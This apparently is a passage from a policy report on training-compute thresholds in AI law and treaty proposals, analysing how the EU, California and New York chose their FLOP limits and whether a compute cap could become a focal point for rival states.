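Regulators also have to decide which operations to count. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of data, then improve it by fine-tuning on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because the later steps usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of, and because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

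The EU, California and New York also count computing power used after pre-training. A model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and another 14 per cent afterwards is therefore over the two states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but would be under it by Heim and Koessler's count. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, which makes it safer to count the later steps.

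### What each number triggers

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | Tell the government about training, security measures and safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (adopted June 2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties began in August 2025 |
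| EU guidelines on general-purpose models (July 2025) | 10^23 | Keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | 10^26 | Much the same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

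None of these thresholds bans the models that exceed it. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must then assess how dangerous it is.

The two states add a second test based on revenue. California's law, as copied in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's revenue test is the same. The amended bill on the New York State Senate website requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million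 for later ones.

By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still override state laws, and in June Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one proposal to do so.

### Where the figures came from

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the executive order on the dangers of models that help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. But the order did not explain why those dangers should begin at 10^26. It presented the figure as a stopgap until the commerce secretary had defined more precisely which models developers should report.

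When President Biden signed the order, its threshold of 10^26 FLOP was well above the compute used to train any known model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimates that GPT-4, released seven months earlier, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about a fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the first model to pass it was probably xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before, so the threshold probably never applied to a released model.

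The EU's threshold of 10^25 is also a round power of ten, but leading models were above it from the start. GPT-4 had already used about twice as much compute, and by the end of 2023 four models in Epoch AI's database exceeded it. The EU rule therefore covered models that people were already using, while the American order covered only the next generation.

The lower EU threshold has the clearest derivation. The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as a rule of thumb for which models count as general-purpose because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Act's preamble had already given that size as a sign of generality. The threshold is therefore based on how versatile a model is likely to be, not how dangerous it is. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above it.

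The 10^26 threshold stayed in use in the United States after the order that introduced it was revoked. California legislators put it in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In January 2025 the Biden administration used the same number in an export rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May. Four months later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept 10^26 but required much less of developers than the bill he had vetoed.

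New York's sponsors had also started with a threshold of 10^26, along with a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the original bill placed duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments she agreed with legislators brought the bill close to California's law, which had already taken effect. Consistency is a good reason for two states to use the same threshold, but it is not evidence that the threshold is right.

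California's legislators wrote that the law should track the frontier and alert the public to serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that smaller or older models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. These goals are a reason to set the compute threshold near the largest existing models, however much compute those models use.

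To calculate a threshold from risk, a government would need a curve showing how the chance of serious harm rises with training compute, and it would have to decide how much risk to accept. Nobody has such a curve. Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, describe the risk from models at different levels of compute as highly uncertain. California's law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but its findings do not connect that definition to its threshold of 10^26 operations.

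The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is easier to understand as a choice of when to start regulating leading models. Their training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 covers them about 20 months earlier in the trend than the American order's threshold of 10^26 would have.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should determine which models deserve a closer look. A company whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and only the test results would determine which safeguards it needs.

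The case for compute thresholds depends mainly on timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test what the model does only once it exists and count its users only after release. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. And since large runs are expensive, a threshold leaves out universities and small firms without a list of exemptions.

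Compute is also related to capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. The Institute for Law & AI's article gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which scored almost nothing on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying ability improves gradually. If the jumps are real, they are a good reason to examine the largest models first, because surprises are most likely there. They also make it harder to predict how much training compute will produce a new danger.

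### What the line can miss

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in her 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She doubted that training compute is a good proxy for risk and thought that any fixed number would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that the paper lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks a threshold measures danger, but it is weaker if dangerous models fall below the threshold, since a threshold used as a first filter is useful only if it catches them.

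Better algorithms are the most predictable way for capable models to fall below the compute thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 by using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. A model as capable as the ones the executive order was written for would then fall below the EU's threshold too.

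Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act as first introduced (also on the New York State Senate website) covered distilled models separately, but the amended definition has no such clause. The EU's count includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which captures part of the compute used in distillation.

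A third gap is that a model's performance can improve after training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also get better answers by doing more computing each time someone uses them, which a training threshold doesn't count. Epoch AI usually estimates undisclosed training compute from a model's test scores, but it stopped doing so for reasoning models because their scores also depend on computing at run time. It thinks the smaller ones, including o1-mini and o3-mini, are probably under 10^25 FLOP.

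Not all of these gaps are reasons to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise it over time, such as evidence that models of a given size are fairly harmless, or better defences against misuse. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies also cross the threshold, and they can less easily afford the duties. The most important consideration is how much harm each kind of mistake does. Including a harmless model means some unnecessary testing and paperwork for a company, while leaving out a dangerous one may mean that nobody outside the company examines it. That favours a low threshold with light duties, but the EU has attached heavier duties to its threshold of 10^25 than California has to its threshold of 10^26.

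### What experts thought

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey ran in autumn 2024, and 166 of them took part.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
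| Some thresholds should depend on dangerous capabilities and safeguards | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should depend on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Of the 98 statements, the experts disagreed most about the one that some thresholds should depend on training compute. They gave more support to using compute to pick out models for more scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but people from the private sector rated this −0.17 on average, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. Companies would face the scrutiny, but they also know the most about how to get more out of a model without more training compute, so the gap could reflect self-interest, expertise or both.

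Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable. Most participants also answered within weeks of o1's release, too soon to have seen how much reasoning models would weaken the link between training compute and ability.

### How many models will cross the line

Calculation has contributed little to choosing the thresholds, but it has been useful for working out their later effects. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each threshold would cover.

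The forecasters started with the world's total AI compute and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in past training compute and another forecaster's estimate of 3.4-fold, with three times as much weight on the second. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They drew models at random until the compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the largest model's share.

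The table gives their median forecast of the cumulative number of models, with the range that contained 90 per cent of the runs.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against past counts. Every actual count for 2020 to 2023 fell within their range, though this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to those years. They had left 2024 out of the fit, except to set the size of that year's largest model. They calculated that there would be 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24.

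Epoch AI's list later grew to 33 models, the newest from mid-2025, plus another 22 that might have been over the threshold. If all 22 were, the total of 55 had already passed the median forecast for the end of the year. The count is uncertain because few companies publish their training compute. Epoch AI has a method of estimating compute from a model's test scores, but when it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

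Epoch AI's own forecast started from spending on the largest training run instead of total computing. It gave about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database, so they could share its errors.

A regulator can use these forecasts to plan. An office with enough staff for the four models that were above 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would be overwhelmed by 165, and would have to hire, lighten the duties or raise the threshold. The number of models above the threshold may differ from the number of models or companies the EU regulates, because the EU does not regulate models sold only in China and may regulate companies that substantially modify someone else's model. The forecasts also don't show whether a model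 above the threshold would be dangerous.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, under which regulators would look up the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. But a model could escape the rules without becoming any safer, just because someone else had trained a bigger one. Whether that matters depends on whether the danger comes from a model's abilities or from its being ahead of everything defenders have seen.

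California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The law requires the department to keep the definition at the frontier, which favours a moving threshold, and to help developers find out before training whether the law will cover them, which favours a fixed one. The department must also take account of federal and international thresholds, but the law does not instruct it to consider whether a shared threshold could help rivals coordinate. A threshold that changes every three months would partly meet both requirements, but a longer training run could start under one threshold and finish under another.

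## Whether a compute threshold can serve as a focal point

The compute thresholds in European and American law do not have to be focal points, because a government can punish anyone who ignores them. A developer that passes 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission whether or not the number means anything to its engineers, and 7 × 10^24 would have worked about as well. The United States and China have no such authority above them. Each would keep to a ceiling on training compute only while it expected the other to, so the ceiling would have to be a focal point that both could recognise and settle on.

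A treaty makes it easier to coordinate on a compute threshold, but negotiators still have to pick one of many numbers that both sides would accept. Schelling thought that even people who can talk need something conspicuous to settle on. After signing, each government still has to believe that the other will stop at the threshold even when it has strong reasons to continue.

### What a limit between rivals needs

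In an appendix on nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that the land a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border was much like the land a hundred miles south of it. An army that crossed the border would still have changed the war, because Soviet leaders could see no other obvious place where it would stop. The border mattered because of what the two sides expected of each other.

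A limit of this kind has to stand out from the alternatives, and both sides have to recognize the same limit and be able to tell when somebody crosses it. There must also be no equally good limit a little further on, because a violator could then claim to be moving to that one.

Numbers usually fail the last requirement. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Training compute has no equivalent of 50 per cent, because its roundest numbers are the powers of ten, and there is always another one ten times higher.

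An arbitrary line can become a focal point because of its history. The thirty-eighth parallel, for example, had divided Korea before the war, and Schelling thought it strongly influenced where the fighting settled.

Schelling also suggested a test in which members of a group each write down a proposed limit on nuclear weapons, as detailed as they like, without consulting one another, and win a prize if their proposals match. He predicted that people who wrote anything but a simple, all-or-nothing limit would match few others. American and Chinese officials could take the same test for AI in an afternoon. As Schelling admitted of his own version, a match would not prove that the limit would hold, but widely scattered answers would suggest that a limit would be hard to maintain.

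### Six candidates

| Limit | Stands out | Both see the same line | Breaches show | No similar line just beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Yes | Mostly | Large runs only | Yes |
| No run larger than the largest so far | Yes | No, companies keep records secret | Poorly | No, a breach sets a new record |
| 10^25 operations | To specialists | If they count alike | Poorly | No |
| 10^26 operations | To specialists | If they count alike | Somewhat better | No |
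| No model with a named capability | Yes | Only with a shared test | After training | Depends on the capability |
| A limit on automated AI research | Only if it means none | No | Poorly | No |

"No further training" comes closest to Schelling's "no gas". But the victims of a gas attack know that it has happened, while outsiders can't see a small training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its definition of training covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning. Yet even this treaty sets a numerical threshold instead of banning all training. Anyone could train without permission up to 10^22 operations, about a week of computing on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so that hobbyists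 don't break the rules by accident.

A freeze at the largest training run so far has the appeal of the status quo, which Schelling thought attracted negotiators strongly. However, few companies publish their training compute, and outside estimates are rough. A developer that broke the limit would also set a new "largest so far" and could then propose the same rule at the higher level. The rule is ambiguous too, because it could let every developer match the largest run in the world or limit each developer to its own largest run, which would keep the leader in front.

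A ban on a named capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, is easy to explain, but it needs a test that both sides accept. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one way to provide it, in which a single auditor evaluates several developers' models and all of them pause if any model fails. But nobody can run the test until the model exists. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Human ability is a landmark that everybody knows, but OpenAI wants the limits to loosen as confidence in safety grows, so they would not stay at that landmark.

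The only all-or-nothing limit on automated AI research is no automation at all, and developers have already passed it. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines would work, and one remarked that a more concrete red line is "more decoupled" from the risk that people worry about. *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project proposal by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), contains an example. They suggest that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. An auditor inside the company could easily check that date, but a nine-month-old model may be dangerous and a new one harmless.

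### The objection to any number

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an online forum essay, argues that "shut it all down" is a focal point because people who hear a garbled version can still work out what everyone else is supporting. If campaigners add a condition, such as evidence that models deceive people, the condition is open to bargaining, and companies will lobby for the wording that suits them. The essay sees the same problem with a compute threshold, since 10^25 is no more obvious a choice than 10^24 or 10^26. It allows that a number might eventually become a focal point.

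The essay predicts more support for a single organisation with the sole right to do AGI research than for a shutdown, because many people would lose money and careers in a shutdown, and each country that joined the organisation would give the others more reason to join. But governments would then need to define what everyone else may not do. The essay predicts that they would use a compute threshold for this, which raises the same unresolved problem again.

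One commenter doubted that people can design focal points, arguing that ideas usually spread first and people then coordinate around them without much reflection. The commenter also suggested an "AI summer", in which developers pause fundamental research and everyone enjoys the AI that already exists.

One can also argue that size is the natural line. The models behind the striking advances of recent years have all been big, and an outsider with no access to a model can still ask how big it is, much as one can ask whether a weapon is nuclear. Unlike being nuclear, though, size is a matter of degree, and the outsider has to rely on an honest answer.

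Most people don't know what 10^26 operations means, but they understand "smarter than human" without explanation. Campaigners might therefore win public support with that phrase, but experts would still have to turn it into a specific compute limit. Unlike the slogan, which coordinates millions of supporters, the limit has to coordinate a few governments and companies whose specialists know the powers of ten very well. For those specialists, 10^25 stands out from 1.7 × 10^25 but not from 10^26.

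### Two developers and three limits

Suppose the leading developer has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and its only rival has used 3 × 10^25. Both increase the size of their largest run fourfold each year, in line with the recent trend. The table shows how a limit on new runs would affect them.

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Leader's threefold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Must cut its runs to a ninth | Must cut its runs to a third | Lasts, if both keep their existing models |
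| 10^26 | Reaches the limit in 1 month | Reaches it in 10 months | Gone after 10 months |
| 10^27 | Reaches the limit in 21 months | Reaches it in 30 months | Gone after 30 months |

The strictest limit suits the leader, because nobody may train a model that rivals the one the leader already has. The middle limit suits the follower, which can more than triple the size of its training runs while the leader can increase its own by only 11 per cent.

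This can prevent agreement. Suppose a race with no limit is worth 0 to each developer, and the added safety from a limit is worth 4 to each at 10^25, 3 at 10^26 and 1 at 10^27. A permanent lead adds 2 to the leader's payoff and lowers the follower's by 2, while an early end to the lead lowers the leader's payoff by 2 and adds 2 to the follower's. At 10^27 the lead ends too far in the future to affect either payoff.

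| Limit | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 1 | 5 |
| 10^27 | 1 | 1 |

Both developers prefer any of these limits to none, but if each insists on its favourite, both get 0. Leaving 10^27 aside, the leader should accept 10^26 only if it is more than 86 per cent sure that the follower will insist on it. The follower should accept 10^25 only if it is more than 71 per cent sure that the leader will insist on it. In the laboratory, a difference of ten cents stopped most pairs from matching, and the differences here are far larger.

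They could solve the problem by talking. If the leader gave the follower something worth between 3 and 5, such as access to its best model, both would prefer 10^25 to 10^26. Rivals who rely on tacit bargaining can hardly arrange such a deal. Schelling warned that they may have to accept a limit that discriminates against one of them, because it may be the only limit they can both find.

The ranking also depends on whether developers must withdraw existing models. If the strictest limit made both developers withdraw every model above it, the leader would lose its advantage at once, and the payoffs at 10^25 would switch to 2 for the leader and 6 for the follower. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so they cap only further training of existing models, at 10^23 operations. This rule favours whoever is ahead when the treaty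 takes effect.

Another difficulty is that the 10^26 limit starts to constrain the leader after a month but the follower only in the tenth month. For the nine months in between, the leader has to restrain itself without any evidence that the follower will stop when it reaches the limit.

### A line that loosens by itself

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, a training run at a limit of 10^26 operations could, after two years, reach a capability that would have needed about 9 × 10^26 when the limit was set.

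| Years after the agreement | Compute that a 10^26 run would have matched at the start | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The thresholds in the last column would keep capability in check, but they aren't conspicuous like the original. Schelling wrote that a car salesman whose rock-bottom price is $2,507.63 is practically pleading to be relieved of the $7.63. A government that proposed 3.7 × 10^24 would likewise invite others to push for a round number.

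At this rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 25 months, so as a compromise the parties could lower the limit by one power of ten roughly every two years. The limit would always be a round number, and a simple schedule might itself become a focal point. However, permitted capability would grow before each cut as if compute had risen almost tenfold, so the parties would have to start well below the level they feared.

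A schedule also depends on steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress in one step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that compute caps will need continual adjustment and, eventually, tests of what models can do. It cites a warning that a threshold low enough to block attacks from miniature AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

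Scher and colleagues would address the cause by banning research into better algorithms. Approved runs above 10^22 could use only techniques on an official list. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to interview. But the compute limit would then depend on the research ban, whose breaches would be even harder to detect because ideas are less visible than data centres.

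Their draft also has a procedure for changing the thresholds. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. If the two disagreed, the old threshold would stand. If some banned research was also continuing, a deadlock would favour whichever country wanted the looser limit.

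### The caps in treaty proposals

The idea of a worldwide compute cap is older than most of the laws. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a treaty whose main provision would ban AI systems above a set amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight later proposals for AI agreements and found four that specify a cap. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues and proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Miotti and colleagues, and by Anthony Aguirre, whose plan for preventing AGI appears in *Chapter 8* (2025) of the essay *Keep the Future Human*.

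| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

Comparing the proposed bans gives the closest thing to a result from Schelling's test. All four start at an exact power of ten, but they differ by a factor of up to a thousand, and only one of the six possible pairs matches. None uses 10^26, the number in American state law. The most common figure is 10^25, which is the threshold for a ban in one proposal and for licensing in two. The comparison is unfair in that the drafters were not trying to match, but they knew some of each other's work, which should have helped.

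Scher and colleagues, who give the fullest reasons for their choice, started low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. Their cap is slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves a margin for better algorithms. As precedents, they cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, published in May, still defines the thresholds in FLOP.

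They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Schelling wanted limits that differ in kind rather than degree, but he was describing enemies who have to find a limit during a war without talking. Negotiators with a written text, an agreed way of counting and inspectors can apply a number more easily than a phrase like "dangerous capability". The draft relies on this when it lets officials authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Inspectors can keep track of these exceptions, which a tacit limit would probably not survive.

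Inspectors first have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one H100 chip. Satellites can usually find a facility of 10,000 because its cooling equipment is far too large for an ordinary building of that size. A facility of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a state tries to hide them, even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

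The next table shows how long a hidden facility would need to reach each cap if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Hidden facility (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

A state could break the 10^24 cap within a month in a building that looks like a supermarket. To break the 10^27 cap within a year, it would have to hide nearly 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult but not impossible. A lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but states would find it harder to trust that others are obeying. Scher and colleagues accept this, and would require states to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring.

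Two of the proposals also limit how fast a facility may compute. Miotti and colleagues would allow 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years, so other countries would have time to react to a breach. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow the same run in under four months.

### Where calculation stops

Once someone proposes a compute threshold, the parties can calculate how soon they must revise it, how large a hidden facility they must be able to find and, with a forecast such as Kumar and Manning's, how many models it would affect.

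It can also show how much a state must expect to gain for cheating to be worthwhile. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that a state should defect if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent, assuming that winning is worth at most 1.5. The figure follows from 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1, where the agreement itself is worth 1, losing is worth nothing and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If winning were worth 3, a chance above 37 per cent would be enough.

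None of this determines where to set the threshold, and limits on how companies divide their computing power have the same problem. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15 per cent of it for capabilities research, and roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Lifland and colleagues suggest at least 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety work. They also propose a simpler temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring 100 per cent for customers. Only the 100 per cent figure stands out, because a slightly different number would work equally well in place of any of the others.

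ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, shows how a calculation can lend precision to what is really an analogy. The forum author wants companies to spend a quarter of their compute on safety once a model scores 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. The quarter is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. For the score, the starting point is that the worst nuclear disaster did about $700 billion of damage and the worst AI attack $3 billion to $6 billion. That is a gap of about seven doublings. If danger doubles with every 5 points, and the best public model at the time of the attack scored 169, the two become equal at about 205. The author admits that this is heavily simplified, but argues that a modest demand with a definite trigger could set a precedent.

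Schelling imagined two parachutists who land apart and have to find each other. If one had idly remarked in the plane that he would head for the highest hill, both would go there, even if the other hated climbing. A proposal can become the focal point without anyone agreeing to it, provided everyone has heard it and it has no rival. There are now several rival proposals for a compute threshold, from 10^24 to 10^27, and each has serious advocates.

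A government could try to make one number prominent by announcing it and staying below it. But the nuclear line gained its authority from the years in which nobody crossed it, whereas Kumar and Manning forecast that developers would release about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 alone. A compute threshold could build a similar record only if rivals stopped crossing it, and they would give up less by stopping at a number that few of them have reached.
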